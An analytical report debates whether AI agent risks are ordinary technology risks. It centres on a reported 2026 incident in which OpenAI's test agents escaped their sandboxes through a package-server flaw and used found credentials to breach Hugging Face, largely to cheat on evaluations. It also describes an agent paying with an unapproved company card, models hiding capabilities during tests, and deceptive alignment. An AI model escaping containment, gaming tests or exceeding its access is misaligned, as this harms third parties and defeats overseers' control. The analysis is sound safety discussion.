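# The argument that agentic AI risks are ordinary technology risks at larger scale

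## What the dispute over AI agents is about

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its AI models could attack software. The tests ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without direct access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly to find a way to cheat on the tests. Many security engineers blamed the breach on ordinary negligence, while many AI safety researchers saw it as a sign that AI agents are becoming hard to control.

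The disagreement predates the breach. In April 2025, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor published an essay with the Knight First Amendment Institute in which they called AI a "normal technology", meaning a powerful tool whose effects and risks resemble those of earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet. On this normal technology view, agents fail in the ways software and organisations have always failed, only faster and more widely, and established safety engineering can manage the risks if people apply it. Others hold that beyond some level of capability an agent works around its safeguards, so agents need new kinds of safeguards, not just more of the old ones. People who hold this second view have no settled name, so this report calls them threshold proponents.

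### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot takes in text and returns text, and the person reading it decides what to do next. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, and it carries out many steps towards a goal with little or no human approval of each one. The tools can include email, a web browser and the means to write code (The Indian Express, *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*), so an agent's errors can have consequences outside the conversation.

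Suppose a user asks for a train seat to Edinburgh on Friday morning for less than £80. A chatbot answers with advice on where to look. The model inside an agent also produces only text, but a program around it runs some of that text as commands and returns the results to the model as new input. The first command opens the user's calendar, which shows a meeting that ends at nine. The second searches a rail site, where the cheapest direct ticket costs £95. The agent then tries splitting the journey at York, which lowers the price to £74. It submits the user's card, but the site declines it. The agent then searches the user's mailbox for another way to pay and finds an old message with the details of the employer's company card. It pays with that card, and the user receives a confirmation.

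The example is invented, but its last steps resemble part of the real breach, in which agents used login credentials they had found exposed on the internet. The user typed one sentence and saw one reply. In between, the agent got past an obstacle in a way that nobody had approved or thought to forbid. Some people will ask why the agent could read the whole mailbox, and others will ask why it used the card. Much of the dispute over agents is the same disagreement on a larger scale.

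### Autonomy, speed and self-propagation

Autonomy means acting over many steps without a person deciding each one. A washing machine has a little autonomy because it fills, heats, drains and spins unattended, but its manufacturer fixed that sequence in advance and could test it. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so nobody can inspect them beforehand.

Experts disagree about how much autonomy the OpenAI agents showed. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, called their autonomy the highest yet seen in a language model used for cyber operations, in WVPE's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* (2026). In the same report, Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected that people had chosen to switch off safeguards and that the system had followed its prompt. The two views are more compatible than they seem,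 because OpenAI's prompt did ask for complex attacks, but the agents apparently chose Hugging Face as a target.

Speed matters because it can leave people too little time to step in. Automated trading systems buy and sell faster than anyone can follow, so a faulty one can do its damage before a supervisor notices. Accounts of the Hugging Face attack conflict on its speed. Bloomberg's sources said the models did in hours what would have taken a human hacker weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). A commentary on WeLiveSecurity, the site of the security firm ESET, counters that the Black Hat security conference dispelled the idea of a lightning-fast attack. OpenAI's own timeline supports the commentary. Agents shared Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, had administrator-level access to several of the company's clusters on 12 July, and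 did not set off the OpenAI alert that led to their discovery until 19 July. Individual steps may well have been much faster than a person could manage, but the whole attack took days, which is long enough for someone monitoring it to stop it.

Self-propagation is when software spreads or copies itself to other machines without a person moving it. It requires no intelligence. In *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok* (2026), Azhar recounts how Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a small program in November 1988 that copied itself from computer to computer. Within a day it had infected some 6,000 machines, a tenth of the internet at the time. A worm like this can use only the weaknesses its author programmed it to exploit, while an agent that spread could look for new ones on every machine it reached.

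In the Hugging Face breach, both access to machines and a way of working spread. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board. A model that copied itself onto an outside computer and kept running there would go further than this breach did.

### The safeguards

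Safety engineering is the set of established methods for keeping hazardous systems safe, such as hazard analysis, redundancy, access limits, monitoring and incident investigation. Lift designers, for example, assume the cable may one day snap, so they fit brakes that grip the rails if it does.

Least privilege means giving a program or person only the access its task requires. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the firm LangGuard AI, thought OpenAI had broken this rule. The sandboxed agents could reach a live server for software packages. He told The Stack that they didn't need this access, because someone outside the sandbox could have put the packages in a read-only location on request.

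Defence in depth layers several safeguards, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. Browser engineers confine each web page to a sandbox, assume that an attacker will eventually break it, and place monitoring and further barriers behind it. A known weakness of this method is common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several safeguards at once. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, a single tsunami flooded nearly all the backup generators. A similar failure happened on a small scale with OpenAI's package server, which the agents used both to leave each other messages and to reach the internet, so one weak component defeated two kinds of isolation.

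A circuit breaker is an automatic rule that halts a process when it passes a set limit. Stock markets added new ones after the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices in which high-frequency trading probably played a part. Circuit breakers are appealing for AI agents because they do not have to wait for a person to notice a problem.

Two further terms come from AI research. Alignment means changing the AI system so that it does what its developers and users intend. Control means placing safeguards around the system that should work even if it is not aligned. Similarly, a bank trains its cashiers to be honest and also counts the tills every evening. In the train ticket example, an aligned agent would ask before using the employer's card, while control measures would keep the agent out of the mailbox or hold every payment until the user confirms it. Most of the older methods,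 including least privilege and circuit breakers, count as control when engineers apply them to agents.

### Who holds which position

Security practitioners tend to blame negligence most strongly. In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, the security engineer Horatau (2026) describes a major operational failure that involved no new AI capability. OpenAI had isolated its agents from one another but let all of them reach one shared component with network access, and he says security engineers have been running into sandbox problems of this kind for more than thirty years. OpenAI's own technical report on the breach, published a few days before his post, supports his argument. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The repairs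 were also ordinary. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists replaced credentials, stricter admission rules for its clusters, and alerts that reach a person within minutes.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the practitioners only in part. In a September 2026 essay on their site, AI as Normal Technology, they accept that known control methods would have prevented the breach. But they do not think that controlling agents is a solved problem, and they expect control to keep pace with capability only if companies invest in it. They also admit that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. Their remaining disagreement with most of the AI safety field is about where to put additional effort. They would put it into control before alignment, and into resilience, which is society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it.

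That preference rests on a model in Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay, in which greater capability gives AI systems more power, and more power leads to loss of control. They accept that capability will probably keep rising, and want to prevent it from turning into dangerous power. In their account, people who fear superintelligence are pessimistic about preventing this, and so focus on making the powerful systems themselves safe.

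The most direct reply to the 2025 essay is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts of AI progress. It disputes six theses in the essay, including that control without alignment is enough to mitigate the risk, that AI progress faces strict speed limits, and that advanced AI will be slow to spread through the economy. The group could be wrong about the pace of adoption and still be right about control, so each thesis needs a separate assessment.

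Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, mostly side with the threshold proponents. Ajeya Cotra, one of three outside researchers who investigated the breach at OpenAI's offices, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it was a major warning shot and possibly the last. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* quotes her remark that, compared with earlier hacks, it felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. That figure is an expert's impression, not a measurement, and it deserves less attention than her reason, which is that future swarms of agents could cover their tracks better than this one did.

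Narayanan and Kapoor find the same clumsiness reassuring. Their continuity hypothesis holds that dangerous agent behaviour becomes visible while it is still weak, which leaves time to correct it. They see the breach as evidence for it because the agents did little serious harm and hid their traces badly. The two sides agree that these agents were easy to catch afterwards, but disagree about whether the next ones will be as easy to catch.

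OpenAI's own assessment partly supports each side. The company calls the breach a "warning shot", evidence that highly capable agents can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. But it adds the condition "without proper safeguards", which roughly matches the practitioners' argument.

### What the normal technology view does not deny

The view is sceptical about the need for a new kind of safeguard, though people often take it for scepticism about the technology. Narayanan told Persuasion in a 2026 interview that he and Kapoor are not AI sceptics and that they expect a transformation perhaps on the scale of electricity, spread over decades. The people who dismissed the breach as a marketing stunt were making a different argument, and a poor one. Platformer points out that OpenAI's models hacked one of the company's partners, that OpenAI did not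 notice for several days, and that law enforcement became involved. John Thickstun, a Cornell computer scientist, called the affair primarily a public-relations story in Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’*, but he also said that language models are getting quite good at finding security flaws and will get better.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that catastrophe is possible. They wrote in 2025 that a misbehaving agent with control of almost every consumer device might cause catastrophic loss of data, and they left military AI out of their analysis because it needs a separate one. By September 2026 they thought agents might soon make large-scale cyberattacks widespread, and they called for urgent action.

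"AI as Normal Technology" applies the word "speculative" more narrowly, to catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system causes disaster by acting against the intent of its developer or user. The paper defines a speculative risk as one whose true probability may be zero, where further research could settle the matter. Its example is an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until more measurements resolved the doubt. The risk of nuclear war is different, because further observation is unlikely to remove the uncertainty. The AI Futures Project objects to creating such a category and then giving it low priority. The objection has some force, since a risk that might be zero might also be large.

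The factual question is whether existing safety methods keep working as autonomy, speed and self-propagation grow. The Hugging Face breach cannot settle it. Where OpenAI had left out a known safeguard, the breach did not show whether that safeguard would have held. Where OpenAI did have a barrier, the result fits the normal technology view less well. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, and the agents got through by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the package server, as OpenAI (2026) stated in an update to its first disclosure. A security engineer can answer that a single barrier is not defence in depth, while a threshold proponent can answer that a more capable agent would find the flaw in a second barrier too. Deciding between them requires cases in which the safeguards were sound and the agents, or earlier automated systems, kept improving.

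## The argument that agents only enlarge familiar failures

Narayanan and Kapoor never set out their case step by step. They describe their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute as the statement of a worldview, and they mention agents only in passing. The security engineers who blamed OpenAI for the Hugging Face breach mostly wrote short reactions to the news. But the two groups reason in much the same way, and the reasoning is easier to test in pieces. For AI agents it comes down to four premises:

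1. Every agent failure belongs to a known class of software or institutional failure.
2. Autonomy, speed and self-propagation change the size of a failure, but not its class.
3. The known remedies act on the class, so they work on large failures as well as small ones.
4. Organisations give a system power only after it has proved reliable, so they have time to apply the remedies.

If all four premises hold, established safety engineering can manage agents, provided people use it. But some premises deserve more confidence than others. The claim about known classes is close to true by definition. The claim about organisations predicts how companies will behave under pressure, and it is the main reason the argument is reassuring.

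### What "normal" means

In the original essay, "AI is normal technology" is a description of present AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat the technology. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) adds that normal does not mean predictable. Narayanan and Kapoor count cars and social media as normal technologies, though nobody could have predicted their social effects from the engineering alone. Chatbots have already brought surprises, such as AI companions, while the wave of AI election manipulation that many people expected did not arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor would have preferred to call the essay "AI as Technology", but thought this would not convey their opposition to treating AI as an exception.

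In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, researchers improve a model, a company builds a product on it, people learn to use the product, and organisations slowly rearrange their work around it. Each step takes time, and at each step someone can intervene. They therefore see benefits and risks as "arising primarily from AI deployment rather than from development", and they worry less than many AI safety researchers about how fast models improve. They apply this reasoning even to AI that improves itself. They argue that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design.

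Narayanan and Kapoor call this a very weak claim, almost a tautology for anyone who already shares their outlook, but it is stronger when applied to agents. OpenAI was testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face and had not deployed them in any ordinary sense. Narayanan and Kapoor have since conceded, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026), that they paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation. One could keep the deployment premise by counting any test that can reach the internet as a deployment, but the laboratory would then need deployment-grade safeguards before anyone outside had tried the product, and much of the time that the chain of causes seemed to offer would be gone.

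### Premise 1: every agent failure belongs to a known class

The AI failures in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay are all of a familiar kind. A tool from the health software company Epic, designed to warn doctors of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in the company's validation. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing the model had used information that would not be available when a warning was needed. "Sydney", the early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, behaved erratically in long conversations because its developers had evidently not expected people to send more than a few messages. Both systems were tested under conditions that differed from real use, which is a very old problem in engineering.

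Several people have described the OpenAI breach as a familiar kind of failure. Debjani Ghosh, a fellow at the Indian government's think tank NITI Aayog, called it a "specification failure" in The Tribune's *OpenAI agents not proof AI is 'out of control', need stronger guardrails*. She argued that people set the wrong boundaries and rewards, and that the models did what they had been trained to do, which was to win the evaluation by any path that worked. Gopal's *Taming 'unsupervised children'* reports that Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, dismissed rogue agents as "talented but unsupervised children" who find new ways to follow instructions. Martin thinks companies can contain such agents by rigorously applying long-established security principles.

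Ghosh and Martin agree that the failure was ordinary, but she blames the goal and he blames supervision, while Keirstead of LangGuard AI blames access. All three could be right, since one event can have several causes. Still, the breach fits each label so easily that it casts a little doubt on the premise. "Specification failure" would also cover an AI that wrecked the world while pursuing a badly worded goal, so it is not reassuring that the breach belongs to the same class.

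The premise that agent failures are familiar needs a stricter test to mean anything. Each failure must belong to a class that was known before the incident, and knowing the class must tell an engineer what to repair. By this test, the premise would be true if investigators who knew security or aviation but nothing about AI could explain each agent failure without missing anything important. The relevant evidence is detailed incident reports, since headlines about a "rogue" agent rarely give the cause.

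Gopal argues that familiar failures do not fully explain the OpenAI case. He points out that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the "children" were not always obedient, which makes them harder to control. A defender of the premise can reply that institutions have long dealt with disobedience in the form of dishonest employees. Banks, for example, separate duties so that no single clerk can both approve a payment and send it. But this reply changes the comparison from faulty software to an untrustworthy person, and a person looking for a way round a rule is a harder problem than a bug.

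### Premise 2: size changes, class does not

When an agent pays for a train ticket with the wrong card, the failure resembles an older one, in which an overnight script with administrator rights deletes the wrong folder. In both cases, somebody let a program run unattended with more access than the job required. Older programs could also act quickly and spread themselves.

| Property of the agent | Older counterpart | What the property enlarges | Established remedies |
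|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Unattended automation with excess permissions | The number of steps before a person looks, and the number of systems within reach | Least privilege, monitoring, audits, reversible actions |
| Speed | Automated trading | The damage before anyone can react | Circuit breakers, fail-safes |
| Self-propagation | Computer worms | The number of machines that one fault can affect | Repair of known software flaws, barriers between networks, variety in software |

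Support for the three rows is uneven. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend applying least privilege from cybersecurity and circuit breakers from system safety to AI. They also argue, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, that most real tasks do not need superhuman reaction times. When one does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and people keep control of the whole. Language models may not be fast by the standards of older threats. Gopal recounts that Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware in 2017, has noted that WannaCry could have infected hundreds of systems in the time ChatGPT takes to answer "hello".

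Self-propagation gets much less attention. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor mention worms only when discussing policy, citing those that attacked Microsoft Windows in the 2000s to illustrate the danger of everyone running the same software. Elsewhere, they list an agent that "escapes" and copies itself among the reasons their optimism about accidents might fail. They class this as a misalignment risk and defer it to their discussion of misalignment, which never returns to copying. In 2026 they used the Morris worm as an analogy, but their original argument leaves a gap on the risk that most worries many threshold proponents.

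The premise holds only if an agent failure ten times as large requires more of the same safeguards, never a different one. It must also hold when the three properties that the table treats separately occur together. An agent that was fast, spread by itself and chose its own steps would have no single older counterpart, and the premise assumes that combining these properties does not create a worse kind of failure.

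Historical cases can provide part of the evidence by showing whether the remedies for small crashes and small worms also worked on big ones. Experiments that keep the safeguards fixed while the agents become more capable or more numerous would provide better evidence. A smooth increase in failures would support the premise, while a sudden jump at some level of capability would count heavily against it.

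### Premise 3: the known remedies act on the class

A password works the same way against a clever intruder as against a stupid one, up to a point. Narayanan and Kapoor explain why that point might be far off by distinguishing capability from power, which their Knight First Amendment Institute essay defines as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans have nearly the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, but their knowledge and tools let them change the planet's climate. They argue that the word "intelligence" blurs capability and power, so people conclude that a very clever system will be very powerful without noticing that this is a separate step.

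A chess program can beat any human, but it cannot pick up a physical pawn unless somebody attaches an arm. An agent's tools serve the same purpose as that arm, and applying least privilege means removing the tools the task does not need. This leaves the model as capable as before. It also does not require anyone to measure the model's capability, which is a real advantage when models change every few months.

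One objection is that capability can help an agent gain power, as it helped OpenAI's agents reach the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor think people will usually be able to block that step because they will have AI too. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help. Chess is an exception because calculation decides the game, and a human partner can do little except defer to the machine. Narayanan and Kapoor think few real tasks are like that.

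In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. These predictions make the argument partly testable. Persuasion matters a great deal for control, since an agent that can talk an employee into handing over a password does not need to hack the system. Narayanan and Kapoor discount experiments in which the person loses little by being persuaded, such as one in which participants could donate a £20 bonus to charity. That is reasonable, because people give to charity anyway, but it also means that ordinary persuasion studies cannot easily prove them wrong.

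#### The remedies they have in mind

Human approval and alignment, two well-known methods of control, play only a small part. If a person has to approve every action, the reviewer soon approves everything without checking, or a competitor skips the review and wins the business. Developers who rely wholly on alignment leave the safety decisions to the AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay collects methods between these two extremes. Auditors can check a system before release and at intervals afterwards. Monitoring can bring in a person when the system behaves in ways its operators did not expect. Fail-safes return a malfunctioning system to a safe state, and formal verification proves mathematically that code meets its specification. Designers can also make actions reversible. If the user in the train ticket example could cancel any payment within an hour, the use of the company card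 would be little more than an annoyance.

Other methods on the list come from AI research and have no long record in other industries, so the word "known" in the premise somewhat overstates how established they are. In these methods, a language model judges whether another model's proposed action is safe, an agent learns to pass uncertain decisions to a person, or a simpler, more reliable AI system oversees a more capable one. A language model used as a judge might share the blind spots of the model it judges, which would be a common-cause failure.

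Safety engineers are also applying their existing methods to AI agents. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) uses System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a technique from safety-critical industries. Analysts draw an organisation and its machines as a control structure, in which each part directs or constrains another, and then look for places where that control could break down. The technique suits the problem well because it treats all safety failures as losses of control. Its success would show that engineers can describe agent failures in existing safety terms, but not that the safeguards they then design will work.

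#### Misuse

Narayanan and Kapoor apply similar reasoning to people who deliberately use AI for harm. Suppose a fraudster wants to trick an employee into revealing a password. The fraudster's program sends a model two separate requests, one to summarise the employee's public posts and one to write a friendly, persuasive email. Neither request is harmful by itself, and the model that writes the email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud. The harm comes from combining the results, which happens only in the fraudster's program. A model that refused every such request would be useless to honest customers.

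According to this argument, the main defences must sit downstream, where the harm would occur. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work regardless of who or what wrote a message, and defenders can strengthen them with AI. Google, for example, has added language models to its fuzzing tools, which feed unusual inputs to a program to expose its bugs. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay counts the same defences as the primary protection against misaligned AI, because a hardened power station resists an agent whether a criminal sent it or it acted on its own initiative. This is one of the essay's best points, but many of those defences are themselves software, and an agent that is good at finding flaws can look for them there.

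So the third premise holds only if limits on access keep working as capability rises and no single skill can defeat every safeguard in a series. Tests in which researchers put sound, layered safeguards around successive models provide evidence on both conditions. In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor were confident about how such tests would turn out, writing that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard", but they have since become more cautious.

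### Premise 4: organisations grant power only after reliability

Self-driving cars are the model for this premise. Engineers let the cars drive in slightly harder conditions, collected data, improved the software and repeated the process. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, went through a similar cycle in hours, but the cars needed more than two decades because no one could allow them to learn by crashing. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call the underlying problem the capability-reliability gap, the difference between what a system can do and what it does dependably. They regard it as a major barrier to useful agents and expect it to slow adoption wherever mistakes have serious consequences.

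They also surveyed about fifty uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old. They attribute this largely to safety. A complicated model is harder to check in advance, so organisations with a lot at stake avoid it.

#### The paperclip maximiser

They also use this premise to answer the best-known story about misaligned AI, in which someone tells a very capable AI to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI takes the instruction literally, reasons that power and resources would help, and eventually turns everything on Earth into paperclips, including what people need to survive.

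Narayanan and Kapoor reply that no organisation would have let such a system get that far. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it takes the order literally, it may ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners will shut it down and redesign it. A system has to behave sensibly with small responsibilities before anyone trusts it with large ones, so a system that takes orders too literally fails long before it controls a factory.

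Archer and Suhendra (2026) give a second sceptical answer in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*. They argue that the story contradicts itself, because an intelligence general enough to take over the world would be able to step back and see that the order was absurd. On their view, the recent incidents show the limits of AI's generality, because today's models carry a plot forward without being able to question it. That may be a good account of what the models lack, but a system that cannot question its instructions could still do great damage if somebody gave it enough access. Narayanan and Kapoor's reply is more useful for anyone designing safeguards, because it depends only on what organisations do, not on what the system understands.

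Their reply would fail, however, if a system behaved well in small matters because it was under observation. AI researchers use the term deceptive alignment for a system that appears aligned during testing but acts differently once it has enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception. They treat it as an engineering problem and think defenders have the advantage, because developers can examine the inside of a model, AI can help to detect deception as well as commit it, and there are further defences downstream. They admit that how much developers can learn from examining a model depends on how it is built and how much companies invest in methods for interpreting it.

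Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that companies train these systems with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a reward. This method is notorious for producing unwanted shortcuts. One program in a boat-racing game learned to circle endlessly and hit the same targets for points instead of finishing the race. Narayanan and Kapoor expected such agents to be more ineffective than dangerous in the open world. The Hugging Face breach seems to conflict with that expectation, because those agents were also taking an unwanted shortcut to a score and were effective enough to get into another company's servers.

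#### Accidents and arms races

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor give the main responsibility for accidents in general to the companies that build and deploy AI. They expect the market to prevent many of them, because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth buying, and they want regulation to address the rest. An arms race could weaken this market pressure. If careless companies win customers from careful ones, every company has a reason to hand over power to AI early.

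Narayanan and Kapoor answer that races in which competitors neglect safety are old and that governments know how to end them. Steamboats, mines, meatpacking plants and early aircraft were all dangerous while their owners could leave the consequences of poor safety to others. When regulators made the owners bear those consequences, the race stopped. Among self-driving car companies, safety even seems to have been an advantage. Waymo had a strong safety culture and pulled ahead, Cruise lost its licence after expanding more aggressively, and Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. Tesla's outcome was still open when they wrote. Four companies are a small sample, but Narayanan and Kapoor believe the link between safety and success is causal.

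The comparison helps their case only where failures are visible. Anyone can see a car crash, and a regulator can trace it to a manufacturer. Social media went differently, as they acknowledge. Its harms were hard to attribute to any one product, competition pushed companies towards feeds that relied more on recommendation algorithms, and regulators moved slowly. Narayanan told Persuasion that research and policy took well over a decade to catch up with social media, and that institutions will have to respond to AI faster. Agents could resemble either case. A customer can check the receipt when an agent spends their money, but outsiders may see no trace of an agent misbehaving inside a laboratory.

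Narayanan and Kapoor are less concerned about arms races between countries. They compare AI accidents with accidents in nuclear power, where the damage falls mainly on the country that cut corners, so no government gains by allowing them. They reserve the comparison with nuclear weapons for military AI. This reasoning assumes that accidents stay local. Accidents involving self-propagating agents would not stay local, and the essay does not consider how they would affect the argument.

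#### When reliability comes second

Some of the essay's own examples show organisations granting power too early. Hospitals used the sepsis tool while it missed most cases, and New York City released a chatbot that advised businesses to break the law. In both cases the testing was poor, people noticed the failure later, and nobody had given the software the final say over anything irreversible. These examples support a weaker premise, that organisations correct their mistakes after the first bad failure. Much of normal life relies on this kind of correction, and it works well enough when people can recover from the first bad failure.

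The stronger version of the argument would need customers who can observe how reliable an agent is, companies that pay for their own failures, and tests that predict behaviour in real use. Evidence on all of these is starting to appear. According to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan have co-written a paper proposing that developers measure agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. Two agents that each book the right train nine times in ten are equally accurate, but if one fails at random and the other fails only on journeys with a change, a customer can work round the second agent's failures. Kapoor and Narayanan also plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests agents, into an early warning system for capabilities that could change the world outside the laboratory.

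Corporate behaviour also provides evidence. Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) reports that fear of rogue agents is leading firms to limit autonomy. This fits the premise, but it fits the weaker version better because the firms were reacting to incidents that had already happened. Adoption figures are useful only if they measure how much people use AI and for what. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, yet it accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours. Those figures are two years old and provide little information about agents. A current count of the agents that can spend money, change production software or act on patient records without approval would be far more informative.

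### Why they prefer resilience to non-proliferation

Even a good safety record includes failures, so Narayanan and Kapoor want societies to be able to withstand them. The main alternative is non-proliferation, which means limiting how many people and organisations can obtain powerful AI. Governments could do this with export controls on chips, licences for building models, or a ban on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run.

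Proponents of this argument doubt that non-proliferation, which would restrict who can build powerful models, could work. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, training is getting cheaper, and malicious groups would ignore a licensing rule. They also think the policy would be dangerous even if it worked for a while. A few companies would supply the models behind thousands of products, and a flaw in one model would affect every product built on it, as with the Windows worms. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* describes the policy as brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads the defences across society. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan adds that non-proliferation makes shocks more sudden, because if a powerful model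 leaks after years of scarcity, nobody will have had to learn to live with it.

The 2025 essay sorts the policies for resilience into four groups:

- protecting democratic foundations, such as a free press and fair labour markets;
- building the capacity to respond, for example through technical expertise in government, research funding and transparency rules;
- defences that help however AI develops, including early warning systems, compulsory incident reports and protection for whistleblowers;
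- measures that spread AI more widely, such as open models, competition between companies and several regulators instead of one.

Threshold proponents could accept most of this list, but the two sides disagree about the last group. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that these measures might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and they recommend pursuing them cautiously and being ready to change course. That recommendation fits awkwardly with their other advice. Because they consider probability estimates of AI catastrophe to be baseless guesses, they tell policymakers to prefer policies that do no harm even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. Open release of powerful models fails that test if the normal technology view is mistaken, since nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. To defend open release, they have to argue that concentrated power is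 the worse danger, which is still a judgement about likelihood even if they give no number.

### Where the authors concede uncertainty

Narayanan and Kapoor are more open about the limits of their argument in the September 2025 guide than in the original essay. They say that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong, because their beliefs support one another. They also make no claim about the distant future, and suggest that someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about factories but would have wasted time trying to predict computers.

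They separate their economic argument, that AI will spread slowly, from their safety argument, that people can control AI without aligning it, and say a person may consistently accept one and reject the other. They understate how connected the two arguments are for agents. Slow adoption gives organisations time to notice unreliable systems, so someone who expects agents to spread quickly has a reason to doubt the fourth premise as well.

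Narayanan and Kapoor make their most specific concession in a footnote, which says their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own design and the improved system does the same. They did not expect this soon, and they do not think it would produce superintelligence, because the external bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful systems would remain, including permissions that people can withhold. In the Hugging Face breach, though, at least one external limit depended on how good the agents were at finding flaws.

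## Why threshold proponents say the argument fails

Most threshold proponents could accept the first two premises. When an agent escapes a sandbox through a flaw in a package server, the failure is familiar, and a thousand agents doing the same thing make it bigger. They object to the third and fourth premises, that known remedies work on large failures as well as small ones and that organisations have time to apply them.

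The AI Futures Project describes its disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor as a clash of whole outlooks. It expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, and it thinks the resulting systems will do most of the things Narayanan and Kapoor consider impossible. Some of its other objections apply to agents that already exist, so they are relevant even to readers who reject this forecast.

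### A hazard that plans

Much of safety engineering depends on hazards not responding to safeguards. If a lift cable snaps, the brakes either grip the rails or fail, and a few hundred tests give an engineer a good idea of which will happen next time. An agent pursuing a goal, however, treats a safeguard as one more obstacle, like the declined card in the train ticket example, and a more capable agent can find more ways round it.

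Planning also makes tests less informative, because a test predicts later behaviour only if the system behaves the same way when it isn't being tested. The latest Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, reports that behaviour that undermines control is now a major challenge to safety testing in practice. For example, a model that can recognise an evaluation might understate its dangerous capabilities.

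Security engineers can reply that their whole field starts from an opponent who plans. Vault designers assume a burglar who has studied the vault, and banks already plan for dishonest clerks. Hall (2026) reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that security experts think the recorded incidents call for tighter oversight rather than panic. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, blames the tools agents are given, and compares giving hacking tools to long-running agents with strapping a weedwhacker to a dog.

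Newport's weedwhacker comparison suggests an easy remedy, which is to take the dangerous tool away from the agent. This works for network access and passwords but less well for skill, since an agent that knows enough about software to repair its flaws also knows a good deal about exploiting them. Narayanan and Kapoor give a related warning that a model too restricted to find bugs would be useless to defenders.

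Threshold proponents have a better reply to the comparison with burglars and clerks. They argue that human insiders are few, slow and possible to deter. If one bank clerk in a hundred is dishonest and every large payment needs two clerks chosen at random, the chance that both are dishonest is about one in ten thousand. If the clerks are replaced with two copies of a model that misbehaves in one situation out of a hundred, the chance that both misbehave could be almost one in a hundred, because whatever sets off the first copy will probably set off the second.

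Speed is a weaker part of the reply. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten quotes the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who thought the attack on Hugging Face moved far too fast for humans to drive the response and that only the company's own AI could keep pace. OpenAI's timeline is evidence against the claim that the attack as a whole moved that fast, and Narayanan and Kapoor would in any case welcome his remedy of using AI for defense.

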